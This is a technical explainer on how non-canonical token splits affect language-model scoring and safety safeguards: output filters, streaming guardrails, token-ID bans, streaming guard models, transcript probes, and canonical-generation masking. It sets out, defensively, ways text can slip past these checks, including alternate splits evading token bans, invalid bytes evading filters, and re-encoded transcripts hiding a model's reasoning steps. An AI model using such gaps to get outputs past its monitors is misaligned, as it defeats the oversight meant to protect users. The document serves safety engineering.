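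The rescaling lets very improbable sequences affect the choice. Suppose answer A has a canonical probability of 0.010 and a non-canonical total of 0.00010, while B has 0.012 and 0.00004. Adding the two numbers for each answer leaves B ahead. After rescaling, B leads on the canonical scores by 55% to 45%, but A leads on the non-canonical ones by 71% to 29%. An equal mixture of the rescaled scores puts A ahead by 58% to 42%.

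The table shows accuracy in percent with canonical scoring and then with the mixture, using weights that Geh and colleagues tuned on separate questions.

| Model | HellaSwag | SocialIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 59.6 → 59.7 | 44.1 → 44.8 | 30.8 → 34.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 54.7 → 55.8 | 48.7 → 48.8 | 30.2 → 30.6 |
| Mamba-130M | 32.4 → 31.6 | 39.1 → 39.8 | 16.6 → 17.6 |

Eight of the nine results improved, but most of the gains are small. With 1,000 questions per dataset, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, but a gain of 0.1 points is still weak evidence of a real improvement.

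Geh and colleagues also estimated each answer's marginal probability from a small number of samples, which improved accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. They expected this gain to shrink with more samples, as the estimate approached the canonical probability. The gain therefore seems to come from giving non-canonical sequences more weight than the model does. The model ranks the answers slightly differently when they are split into other tokens, and that ranking is occasionally better.

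### Phantom edits

In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) studied tokens that models wrote themselves. They put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, skipping very common words, and told open models from four families to replace the bracketed words and change nothing else. Across more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes wrote a new word, sometimes copied the old word in the same tokens, and sometimes wrote the old word in different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues call the last outcome a phantom edit.

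They explain phantom edits by the fact that a model works with token numbers rather than letters. For example, one tokenizer encodes "unbelievable" as token 66917, but a model can also write it as [un, bel, ievable], which has three entirely different numbers. In their account, the model treats this change of numbers as a completed edit, although a reader sees the same word. Phantom edits occurred in small and large models alike. Ayoobi and colleagues sort them into eight types:

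| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Leading space added or dropped | "February" with and without a space in its token |
| Space split off or joined on | " Guy" → a space, then "Guy" |
| Newline in place of a space | " However" → a newline, then "However" |
| Word split into pieces | unbelievable → un, bel, ievable |
| Name split differently | Dorm, er → D, orm, er |
| Prefix or suffix split off | repaid → re, paid |
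| Acronym split | HIV → H, IV |
| Final s split off | rights → right, s |

Most of the phantom edits analyzed in detail are probably not non-canonical sequences. In Gemma3-4B, 72% of them replaced one token with one other token, mainly the same word with or without a leading space. The brackets may explain this. A tokenizer encodes a word without a leading space when it directly follows a bracket, but usually includes the space when the word follows another word. A model that drops the brackets and copies the word will therefore use a different token, and its output can still be canonical. Only 19.7% of the phantom edits used more tokens than the original, and some of those only split off a space.

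Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% of trials, and most models made more real replacements. They take this as evidence that the models could already do the task but the alternative tokens had masked this ability. But blocking tokens that spell the old word makes that word harder to copy, whatever the reason for copying it, so real replacements should increase even if the models had failed to follow the instruction.

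The instruction may cause the genuine re-splits, such as "HIV" written as [H, IV], by lowering the probability of the word's usual token but not of other tokens that begin the same word. The model would then produce the same outputs without treating the edit as done, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Random splits and the models' own

Most of these experiments split text much more disruptively than models do. When Dong and Qin re-encoded real outputs, at most 0.08% of the tokens changed. The closest prompts in the experiments had up to 5% more tokens, and on these Qwen3-8B lost only 0.1 percentage points in English. A few odd splits in an English text are therefore unlikely to change a capable chat model's answers much on average, although they could still change its answer to a question on which it is undecided.

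The same test is less reassuring for Hungarian, where scores fell by 7.8 points. Hungarian builds long words much as Turkish and Swahili do, and models write more non-canonical sequences in those two languages than in English. Non-canonical splits may therefore be most common in the languages where they lower performance most.

The experimenters also put the unusual tokens in the user's prompt rather than in the model's own output. Fine-tuning tests by Zheng and colleagues suggest that chat models tolerate them there because a marker separates the prompt from the response. When a model writes a non-canonical sequence itself, no marker separates it from the words that follow. GPT-4o mini tends to repeat its own unusual splits, which shows that they can influence later tokens, though the text stayed normal in that case. A direct test would replace the non-canonical splits in a half-written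 answer with canonical ones and compare how the model continues from each version. None of these studies ran that test or included the frontier models of 2026.

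## Can a filter that reads decoded text miss a non-canonical output?

An unusual token split can't hide harmful output from a filter that checks the complete text the user receives, though the filter can still miss it for other reasons. Streaming or faulty decoding can prevent the filter from checking that text. Non-canonical sequences also complicate predictions of how often a model will write a particular string.

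### Why the split does not matter

Suppose Llama 2 writes "Tokens" and a filter's word list contains that word. The filter runs after the software decodes the sampled tokens. The canonical [Tok, ens] and the non-canonical [Tok, en, s] both decode to "Tokens", so the filter catches both.

The same is true if the filter uses a classifier instead of a word list. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, runs both the prompt and the model's answer through several classification models.

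In symbols, let F(x) be 1 if the filter blocks the text x and 0 if it does not. The probability that the filter blocks an output is

P(block) = Σ p(s) × F(dec(s)) = Σ p(x) × F(x),

where the first sum runs over all token sequences s and the second over all texts x. The sums are equal because all the sequences that decode to a text have the same F, and their probabilities add up to the text's marginal probability p(x). The block rate therefore already includes the non-canonical probability. If a model answers "Tokens" 1% of the time, the word list blocks 1% of its answers, although the canonical sequence may account for only 0.996%.

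The rate of missed harmful outputs is calculated the same way, but with 1 − F(x) in place of F(x) and a sum over harmful texts only. Some filters are partly random, such as a language model judge that may give different answers for the same text. F(x) is then the probability that the filter flags x, and the argument still holds if that probability depends only on the text. A developer can therefore test such a filter on stored text without keeping the sampled tokens.

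### What a classifier reads

Many classifiers are themselves language models. They encode the decoded text with their own tokenizers, so their input is canonical for them, whatever token sequence the first model generated. They therefore avoid the accuracy losses that *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* measured with random splits.

Guard models still make mistakes, and some make many more in languages other than English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares several of them by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses harmful text or flags harmless text.

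| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict setting) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 |

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains this by arguing that a guard may be able to reason in other languages but has never had to separate safe from unsafe text in them. The table fits this explanation, since Qwen3Guard loses almost nothing in Arabic while WildGuard loses 30 points.

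In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues studied a related failure, in which chat models answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. They sent 315 requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each. They fitted a statistical model to separate a chat model's general robustness from the difficulty of the request, the effect of the language, and any extra difficulty a request has in a particular language.

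Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in that extra difficulty, although a few bad translations stood out, such as "hot-wire a car" rendered as "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Models failed most often in English in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations.

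In these results, requests with extra difficulty were most common in Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%), and chat models also write many non-canonical sequences in Swahili. Scarce training data could contribute to both. Text filters might therefore fail more often in languages where non-canonical output is more common, even though splitting the same text into different tokens would never change a filter's result.

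### Words that arrive in parts

Many services stream their output, sending text to the user while the model is still writing, so the filter has to work on incomplete text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) shows how "Hello, I am an Agent" might arrive if the service applied its guardrail about every three characters: "Hel", "lo, ", "I am", " an", " Age", "nt". A word list that checked each piece separately would miss "Agent". The default interval is 50 characters, which splits fewer words but still splits some.

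One remedy is to let consecutive checks overlap. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software by default checks 200 new tokens at a time together with the previous 50, according to the company's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If a phrase of up to 50 tokens crosses a boundary, the next check contains all of it.

This overlap is measured in tokens, so the way text is split slightly affects how much of it the overlap covers. Chatzi and colleagues found that closed models sometimes used up to 15% more tokens for the same text. At that rate, the overlap would hold about 13% less text, and a phrase near the limit could fall partly outside it.

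No fixed overlap is long enough for every rule. For example, if a rule matches one word followed by another anywhere on the same line, the gap between them can be longer than any fixed overlap. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes a filter that instead records how much of each pattern it has matched so far. It checks every new chunk before release and withholds the one that completes a match. Frost proves that this gives the same decision at each chunk as searching all the text so far, and finds no mismatch in 101,653 test cases.

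Even this filter can block or pass the same text depending on where the chunks end. Suppose a rule blocks any output that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words, and the model writes "color shapes". If "shapes" arrives in one chunk, the rule does not match. If a chunk ends after "shape", the filter matches it as a whole word and blocks the output before the "s" arrives.

When each token is its own chunk, a non-canonical split can trigger a false alarm, but it cannot cause a miss, because the last check covers the complete text and would find any remaining match.

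A guard model that encodes text in chunks as it arrives can also end up with non-canonical input, even if the first model's output was canonical. For example, if it encodes "wor" and "ld" separately, it may read different tokens than if it had encoded "world". Encoding all the text so far at each check avoids this but takes more computation.

A guard may also have a limit on how much text it can read. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window at the start and another at the end. Two windows of that size cover at most 4,096 tokens, so the middle of a longer response would go unchecked.

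### Checking before release

A filter may detect a violation only after the user has received the text. By default, NeMo Guardrails sends each chunk to the user before checking it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models. The default mode holds text back until the scan finishes, while the asynchronous mode sends it immediately and can block only what comes later.

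Holding text back doesn't have to add much delay. The guard in *SentGuard* (2026) checks text one sentence-sized chunk at a time, taking 36 milliseconds per check on average. An average response in its tests has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds in total. If the model keeps generating during the checks, the paper's formula gives an added delay of only 36 milliseconds, as long as the model generates no more than about 278 tokens per second.

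*Predict, Don't React* (2026) gives a similar condition for guards that check every token. If the guard takes less time per decision than the model takes per token, it can stop a token before the user receives it. If the guard is slower and the output is buffered, the text appears only as fast as the guard can check it.

### Characters that arrive in parts

Because many tokenizers work on bytes, a token can end partway through a character. In UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, the logical symbol ∀ has three bytes. A tokenizer may put two of them in one token and the third in the next, so neither token is valid text by itself.

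*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoding tokens separately and joining the results can give different text from decoding them together. Common decoders replace invalid bytes with a special character, usually displayed as a question mark in a diamond. If ∀ is split across two tokens, a program that decodes them separately loses the symbol. Several widely used programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang, had bugs of this kind.

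The usual fix is to hold back incomplete bytes until the rest of the character arrives. This works within one stream, but it can't restore characters that a program has already decoded in separate parts. Firestone and colleagues split the twelve tokens of a Sanskrit phrase into groups of five and seven and decoded each group with this fix, but the joined text was still wrong.

A filter that reads decoded text can miss an output if the user's program decodes it differently. If both decode it the same way, the filter checks the text the user sees, even though that text may be wrong. Suppose a filter's word list includes "Tokens", and a model writes "Tok", one invalid byte, and "ens". The filter's decoder puts a replacement character in place of the byte, so the filter finds no match. The user's program drops the byte and displays "Tokens".

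The Unicode standard, which defines UTF-8, strongly discourages dropping invalid bytes this way because joining the text on either side can create a new meaning, which is especially dangerous in program code.

An output with an invalid byte fails the usual round-trip test, so this is a real case of a non-canonical output getting past a text filter. The invalid byte causes the miss, though, and splitting a valid word into different tokens would not. Developers can avoid the problem by decoding each output once and giving the same string to the filter and the user.

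Evidence on how often models write invalid bytes comes mainly from difficult tests. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 355 million parameters on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. They gave it only the first two bytes of a character and scored whether it continued with valid bytes. The score was 96.2% for common characters, 95.3% for rare ones and 87.0% for characters that never appeared in training. These scores include partial credit for unfinished characters, and the share of fully valid outputs was substantially lower.

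Ordinary writing rarely starts in the middle of a character, so these scores are weak evidence about normal use. Moon and colleagues hypothesize that attackers might use rare byte sequences to get outputs past safety filters.

Larger models can make such errors too. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that was converted to write one byte at a time and occasionally produced invalid sequences. Allowing only valid next bytes removed them.

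### Predicting how often a model will write a string

Some safety decisions depend on a prediction made before the model writes anything. A developer may estimate how often a model will reveal a phone number or reproduce a copyrighted passage, and use the estimate to decide whether to release the model or how many requests to allow.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a cheap way to do this. The developer encodes the string and has the model score that one sequence, which gives the probability p of writing it in a single attempt. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is then

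1 − (1 − p)^n.

Solving for n gives the number of attempts an attacker would need to reach a chosen chance of success. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep users below this number by limiting their requests.

The score is a common shortcut that counts only the canonical sequence and leaves out all the others for the same text, as Vieira and colleagues point out in their 2025 work on canonical encodings. The true probability is the score divided by the canonical share. For "Hypnopaturist", which has a canonical share of 0.0004, the true probability is 2,500 times the score.

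Suppose a model writes that word in one of every 1,000 answers. The word's canonical score would be one in 2.5 million. An attacker would need 693 attempts for an even chance of seeing the word, but a developer who relied on the score would expect it to take about 1.7 million. The word would appear about ten times on average in 10,000 requests, a limit the developer would consider safe.

Hayes and colleagues checked their method by sampling 1,000 outputs from Pythia 6.9B, an open model, for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed frequencies agreed with the predictions. But they counted an output as a match only if it had the same tokens as the target, so the check could not show whether the model also produced the passage with other tokens.

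### Which strings are at risk

A string's true probability can be many times its score only if the score is low, because no probability can exceed 1. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 1 13B had a 0.1431 probability of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with exactly the right tokens. The true probability of that text could therefore be at most seven times as high.

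An estimate that counts only the canonical token sequence is more likely to be too low for rare names, technical terms and names in computer code, since models often split them in unusual ways. For "HEADER_DELIMITER", the canonical sequence has a 0.010 share of the string's total probability, so the estimate would be 100 times too low.

The error can be even larger for long passages. At GPT-2's average gap on Wikipedia, the estimated probability of a 3,200-character passage would be about 65,000 times too low. For a passage the model has not memorized, the probability is still negligible after correction. The canonical share is probably much higher than average if the model memorized the passage from canonical training data. The error is therefore most likely to affect a practical decision when the string is short and rare.

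Sampling settings also change the error. Cooper and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which excludes many non-canonical continuations. A developer should calculate both the score and the canonical share with the service's sampling settings.

### Better estimates

The simplest fix is to sample many outputs, decode them, and count how often the string appears. This counts every tokenization of the string, but rare strings require many samples. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a string with a 1% probability has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 samples. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples.

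Some probabilities are far too small to estimate by sampling, so measuring them requires scoring token sequences directly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that, for Llama 3.1 70B, probabilities as low as 10^−27 could be evidence that the model had memorized a passage from a book.

For a short string, a developer can list several likely ways to split it into tokens, score each one, and add the probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the string's true probability. For "Hypnopaturist", adding the single sequence [Hyp, no, patu, rist] raises the share of that probability covered from 0.04% to 99.5%. For longer strings, importance sampling can estimate the marginal probability, although it may miss some high-probability sequences.

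The probability that an output begins with a given string must also include cases where a token runs past the end of the string. For example, an output can begin with "Hello wor" because the model wrote the token " world". Vieira and colleagues' 2024 work on character probabilities includes these cases by adding up the probabilities of all outputs that start with the string. Hayase and colleagues' byte-level method also includes them but leaves out non-canonical sequences, so it corrects only part of the error.

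Developers can also estimate the probability of harmful outputs without choosing a string in advance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that importance sampling with 1,000 samples mostly agreed with ordinary sampling with 10,000 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. To count non-canonical outputs correctly, the program must calculate the importance weights from the sampled tokens. Re-encoding the text first would give each non-canonical output the weight of a different token sequence.

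## Which safeguards depend on the token sequence itself?

A safeguard depends on the token sequence if it can give different verdicts on the same text when that text is split into tokens differently. Bans on particular token IDs have this dependence, and so do guard models that read another model's tokens or internal states as it writes. Reviews of stored transcripts and checks on prompts can have it too if the software handles tokens at one stage and text at another. Most of these problems are simple to fix. But developers have rarely tested such safeguards on non-canonical sequences, so it is unclear how often the split changes a verdict in practice.

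### Rules written in token numbers

The programs that run models let operators attach rules to token numbers, known as IDs. The program changes the scores of the listed tokens just before each draw, which takes almost no computation. vLLM, for example, offers these settings:

| Setting | Effect | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| `stop` | Ends the output at a given string | Decoded text |
| `stop_token_ids` | Ends the output at a given token | Token IDs |
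| `logit_bias` | Raises or lowers the scores of given tokens | Token IDs |
| `allowed_token_ids` | Permits only the given tokens | Token IDs |
| `bad_words` | Blocks given words | Token sequences |

vLLM's `bad_words` setting blocks token sequences, even though the operator types in ordinary words. vLLM converts each word to a token sequence. Once the model has written all but the last token of that sequence, vLLM blocks the last token.

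Suppose an operator bans "Tokens" from Llama 2's output. The canonical sequence is [Tok, ens], so the rule blocks ens after Tok. The model can still write [Tok, en, s], which a reader sees as the banned word.

Blocking a token makes the model more likely to write the banned word with other tokens, because the blocked token's probability passes to the others. The ban therefore lets through more than 0.4% of the word's occurrences, even though the canonical sequence normally holds 99.6% of its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after Tok the model gives ens a probability of 95%, en 0.4% and all other tokens 4.6% together. Blocking ens scales the remaining 5% up to 100%, which raises en to 8%. If s always follows en, the model now completes the banned word in 8% of the cases in which it has written Tok.

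In Ayoobi and colleagues' test of phantom edits, blocked words still appeared, spelled with other tokens, in up to 5% of trials.

Even a canonical sequence can get past a token ban. A tokenizer usually encodes a word differently when a space comes before it, so an older version of vLLM encodes each banned word both with and without the space. It bans the encoding with the space only if that encoding starts with a different token from the one without the space and has the same number of tokens. If a word takes two tokens without the space and one with it, the ban covers only the two-token encoding, although the one-token encoding is more common in running text.

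A bias on a single token covers even less. In GPT-2, lowering the score of the token for "the" does not affect [th, e] or the separate token for "the" with a space before it. A bias can also affect words it was not meant to, since one against the token "ens" would affect every other word that contains this token. Similarly, leaving a word's own token off a list of permitted tokens does not block the word if shorter tokens on the list can spell it.

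vLLM lets operators define stop rules as strings or token IDs, and SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* lists the same two options. Suppose an application treats "DONE" as the end of an answer, and the tokenizer has a single token for it. A rule that matches that token's ID would miss the same text produced as two tokens, [D, ONE], and the model would keep writing. A string rule would stop it in both cases. IDs are still the better choice for special tokens, such as the one that ends a turn. vLLM leaves these out of the decoded text by default, so a string rule would not find them.

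vLLM can also end an output early when the model gets stuck repeating itself. The detector looks for repeated patterns of tokens, so a phrase that comes back in a different split can break the pattern. This is probably rare, because models tend to keep a word's split once they have used it.

A ban has to check decoded text to cover every split. After drawing a token, the program decodes the output with that token attached and searches it for the banned word. If the word is there, the program discards the token and draws another. Some token has to complete the word in any split, so the check catches every split. In the example, it would discard the s after [Tok, en]. The check takes more computation than a list of IDs, and it still misses misspellings because they decode to different text.

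### Guards that read tokens as the model writes them

A guard that classifies finished text encodes that text with its own tokenizer, which removes any unusual splits. Some newer guards classify each token as it arrives, so they can stop a harmful answer early.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a language model with added classifiers. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the service forwards each new token to the guard immediately. The guard computes a hidden state for the token, and a classifier turns this state into probabilities for three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. The guard flags a response only when it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial.

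To train the guard, Zhao and colleagues had to find the token at which each harmful response became harmful. They cut the response off after each token and had several models continue it. They then picked the first token where at least 85% of the completed responses were unsafe or controversial and a large judge model, given only the text up to that point, also classified that text as unsafe. They gave that token and all later ones the label of the whole response.

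The split can change this guard's verdict because different tokens produce different hidden states, which a classifier may place on different sides of its threshold. The two-in-a-row rule also counts tokens rather than words. If the guard classifies only one word as unsafe, it flags the response when the model has split that word into two tokens and both are classified as unsafe, but not when the word is a single token. An unusual split could therefore cause a false alarm even if the guard recognized the word correctly.

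The model being protected determines whether the guard receives non-canonical splits. Qwen recommends pairing the guard with models that share Qwen3's tokenizer, because it can read their tokens directly. For any other model, the operator has to re-encode the text with Qwen3's tokenizer and feed in the new tokens as the text grows. This removes the protected model's splits, but a word that arrives in two parts can still be encoded non-canonically. The operator can avoid most such cases by holding back an unfinished word until the next space arrives.

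Re-encoding the whole text at each check would also work, but a guard that starts from the beginning each time must process many more tokens. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with the non-streaming version of their guard, submitting all the text so far after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token response, that adds up to 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 16,896 tokens, compared with 1,024 for the streaming version.

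Neither Qwen's instructions nor the technical report describes a test on non-canonical sequences. The example code encodes a finished answer and feeds its tokens to the guard one by one, so the guard receives only canonical tokens. The benchmarks also consist mostly of stored text. The closest thing to a live test used the guard to monitor Qwen3-4B, which has the same tokenizer, and make it back up and try again after unsafe text. Without a reasoning phase, this raised the model's safety score from 47.5 to 85.7. Some of its outputs may have been non-canonical, but Zhao and colleagues did not score them separately. There were probably few, given the low rates Dong and Qin found for two other Qwen3 models.

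In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a second check to Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the guard flags a token, a copy of the guard with extra trained weights predicts how the answer will continue and reasons about the whole answer. The system blocks the answer only if both the guard and the copy classify it as unsafe. The researchers also retrained the first guard to catch more attacks. With GPT-4o as the protected model, the combined system refused 7.2% of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 28.4% for the original guard. The share of successful attacks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%.

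The second check reads the answer as part of a new prompt, which its tokenizer presumably encodes in the usual way. It could therefore correct a false alarm caused by an unusual split, but not a miss, because it reviews only what the first check has flagged.

The experiments do not test this. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as the protected models. Neither shares Qwen3's tokenizer, so the guard must have read re-encoded text, without the token splits that the two models produced.

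*PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) describes a guard that uses the protected model's hidden states instead of running a second large model. As the model processes each token, the guard copies hidden states from several layers, combines them with learned weights, and passes the result to small classifiers. The guard slows a 122-billion-parameter model by at most 2.3%. On harmful responses, the best version for a 9-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 86.0, compared with 83.0 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

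*PGuard* cannot re-encode the text into canonical tokens, because the guard reads the states that the model computes during generation. If the model generates a non-canonical sequence, the guard reads the states for that sequence. They are probably close to the states for the canonical sequence, since chat models rebuild split words in their early layers, but not identical.

One version of the guard also keeps running averages of earlier hidden states, and their memory is measured in tokens. At each token t, it updates an average m using the new state h:

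m_t = α × h_t + (1 − α) × m_(t−1), with α = 1 − e^(−1/λ).

The constant λ sets how long the memory lasts: after n further tokens, a state's weight in the average has been multiplied by e^(−n/λ). If λ were, say, 50, a state from 100 tokens ago would keep 13.5% of its original weight. If the same text took 115 tokens, the state would keep 10.0%, so a warning sign earlier in the answer would count about a quarter less even though the words were the same. In its benchmark tests, the guard also scored only every tenth token, so one extra token moves all the later checks to slightly different points in the text.

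PGuard's main tests do not measure the effect of any of this, because the benchmark responses are mostly stored text that the protected model did not write. In one test that imitated deployment, a Qwen3.5 model wrote new responses to adversarial prompts, and a second guard reviewed the ones that PGuard flagged. The average score rose from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely because of fewer false alarms. The new responses may have included non-canonical sequences, but the results do not separate them. This setup has the same limit as FreoStream's, since the second guard cannot catch what PGuard missed.

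Developers could test a guard directly with little effort by feeding it the same labeled responses in several token splits, including those that models had sampled, and counting how often the verdict changed. If it changed often, they could train the guard on random splits, which made Steger and colleagues' small model almost insensitive to how text was split. Operators can also run an ordinary text filter on the finished answer, or prevent non-canonical output during generation.

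### Transcripts that a reviewer encodes again

Many services store conversations as text, which is enough for a reviewer who reads only the words. Other reviewers run the model on the transcript again and examine its hidden states, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property in them. The software must first encode the stored text, which produces the canonical token sequence. If the model originally wrote a non-canonical sequence, these reviewers examine different hidden states from the ones the model had while writing.

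Re-encoding can also hide intermediate steps. A model runs through its layers once for each token it writes, so the number of tokens limits how much step-by-step work it can do. If re-encoding replaces three tokens with one canonical token, the transcript no longer shows two of the steps.

For example, a small demonstration posted online in 2026 used a two-layer toy model trained to add numbers, with tokens of one to three digits. The model was too small to work out a three-digit answer in one step, but it could write the answer correctly one digit at a time. The tokenizer encodes the whole answer as one token, so after re-encoding, the model seems to have done the sum in one step.

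This demonstration shows that a re-encoded transcript can mislead a reviewer, but it shows very little about deployed models. The experimenter chose a model size that would fail at one-step addition and trained the model directly on answers written in single digits. A somewhat wider model began to succeed at one-step addition. The demonstration does not show that a model would learn to work this way by itself, or that a large model would benefit from it. The transcript also still showed every digit of the answer, so a human reader would have missed only the number of steps.

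The loss from re-encoding ordinary outputs is usually small. In Dong and Qin's count, re-encoding left most answers unchanged and changed only a few tokens in each of the others. It mostly merges tokens, so a reviewer of an affected transcript would usually see fewer steps than the model took. This distortion matters most for reviews that depend on exact positions, such as a probe applied to one particular word.

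The fix is to store the token IDs along with the text. At four bytes per ID and about four characters per token, this roughly doubles the size of an uncompressed English transcript. The record must also include the prompt's token IDs and the exact tokenizer version, because the same IDs can stand for different text under another vocabulary.

A reviewer who has the token IDs can rerun the original sequence. vLLM has a debugging option that outputs a given list of token IDs instead of sampling new ones, while the model still computes its real probabilities at each step. The reviewer can then see how likely the model was to choose each token. If the reviewer re-encoded the transcript instead, these probabilities could be badly wrong for a word like "Hypnopaturist".

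Outside reviewers often cannot get the token IDs. The services that Chatzi and colleagues used for GPT-5 mini, Gemini and Claude did not return them. A reviewer could still save the reported token count and compare it with the token count of the re-encoded text, which would reveal some of the cases where the two sequences differ.

### Prompts that arrive as token IDs

An interface that accepts text encodes it with the model's tokenizer, so the user cannot choose how it is split. If the interface accepts token IDs instead, it passes them to the model unchanged, even when the sequence is non-canonical. Some programs, such as SGLang, accept both. Qwen's example for running its guard with SGLang encodes the conversation first and then passes in the token IDs.

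Researchers have found that safety training works less reliably when the prompt contains unusual token splits. A text filter on the input does not fully solve this problem, because it can judge the words correctly while the model still receives the original tokens and may respond to them differently. Operators who accept token IDs from outside users should therefore decode them, run any input checks on the resulting text, and encode that text again so that the model receives it in canonical form.

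Special tokens, such as those that mark where each message begins and ends, need separate treatment because decoding may drop them or turn them into ordinary characters. The safest approach is to decode and re-encode each user message separately, treat everything in it as plain text, and have the service add the markers by ID. If a message's token IDs decode to invalid bytes, the service can reject the message instead of guessing what the user meant.

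If an application sends the whole conversation back as text at each turn, the service re-encodes the model's earlier answers along with everything else. Unusual splits then disappear from the context, so they cannot influence later answers. But the model now receives a different sequence from the one it generated. Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning try to avoid this mismatch, and they can do so by keeping the sampled IDs for the model's own answers and re-encoding only text from outside the model. In either case, a complete record has to include both the tokens the model received at each turn and those it generated.

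Re-encoding also removes useful splits, such as grouping digits from the right, which helped with arithmetic in Zheng and colleagues' tests. A service could still group digits this way by a fixed rule of its own, which would give every user the same split for the same number.

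## Can non-canonical sequences be ruled out, and at what cost?

Software can rule out non-canonical sequences by blocking every token that would make an output non-canonical. In tests, this hardly slowed models down and only slightly lowered the quality of their answers. Blocking also changes which texts a model writes, because a word that the model usually splits non-canonically becomes less likely to appear at all. Training models on varied splits makes them better at reading unusual splits, but probably also more likely to write them.

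### Masking one token at a time

Vieira et al. and Chatzi et al. independently proposed canonical generation in 2025. At each step, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would make the output non-canonical. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token. Because of the prefix property, checking each step is enough to ensure that the final output is canonical.

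For example, take the toy vocabulary {a, ab, b, c, ca, cab}, whose rules encode "ca" as [ca] and "cab" as [cab]. Suppose the model has written c and gives the next token these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Still canonical? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.50 | Yes | 0.556 |
| End of output | 0.25 | Yes | 0.278 |
| c | 0.10 | Yes | 0.111 |
| ab | 0.06 | No | 0 |
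| a | 0.04 | No | 0 |
| ca | 0.03 | Yes | 0.033 |
| cab | 0.02 | Yes | 0.022 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.90, so the software divides each of them by 0.90.

With plain byte-pair encoding, the software only has to check the new token against the one before it, without encoding the pair in full. Vieira and colleagues look for a merge that crosses the boundary between the two tokens and that the encoder would have applied before it finished building them. For example, in GPT-2's [Th, ing], the rule that joins h to ing ranks above the rule that builds Th, so the encoder would have formed "hing" first. This shows that the pair is non-canonical, and the check can stop.

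GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, nearly all of them canonical, so a list of the forbidden pairs is much shorter than a list of the permitted ones. In their conference presentation, Vieira and colleagues suggest computing the forbidden tokens in advance and using them to mask the model's scores.

### Checking only a few tokens

Checking the whole vocabulary at every step is unnecessary, because the model would rarely pick a forbidden token anyway. Chatzi and colleagues avoid it with the Gumbel-Max trick, a way of sampling by adding random noise:

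1. Draw a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail.
2. Add it to the natural logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Rank the tokens by the result.
4. Go down the ranking and take the first token that keeps the output canonical.

Taking the top token without checking it is ordinary sampling, and the default sampler in PyTorch, a common machine learning library, works this way. Skipping the forbidden tokens gives exactly the rescaled probabilities in the table.

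If the permitted tokens have a total probability of P, the method needs fewer than 1/P checks on average. In the example, 1/P is 1.111 and the average is 1.105. The average is lower because the method never checks the same token twice, which could happen if it drew again from scratch after each failure. If only one token in a thousand would be non-canonical, the average is below 1.001 checks per token.

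With the same random numbers, canonical generation and ordinary sampling produce the same output until ordinary sampling picks a forbidden token, so outputs that were already canonical don't change.

### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking replaces each non-canonical output it prevents with a canonical output that has the same beginning. This can make some canonical outputs too common. Suppose a model starts with b or c with equal probability. After b, it always generates c and stops. After c, it generates b or ab with equal probability and stops.

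| Output | Original model | Masking each step | Conditioning on the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [b, c] | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| [c, b] | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| [c, ab] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the original model, [b, c] is twice as probable as [c, b]. Masking makes them equally probable, because all the probability of [c, ab] goes to [c, b], the only canonical output that starts with c.

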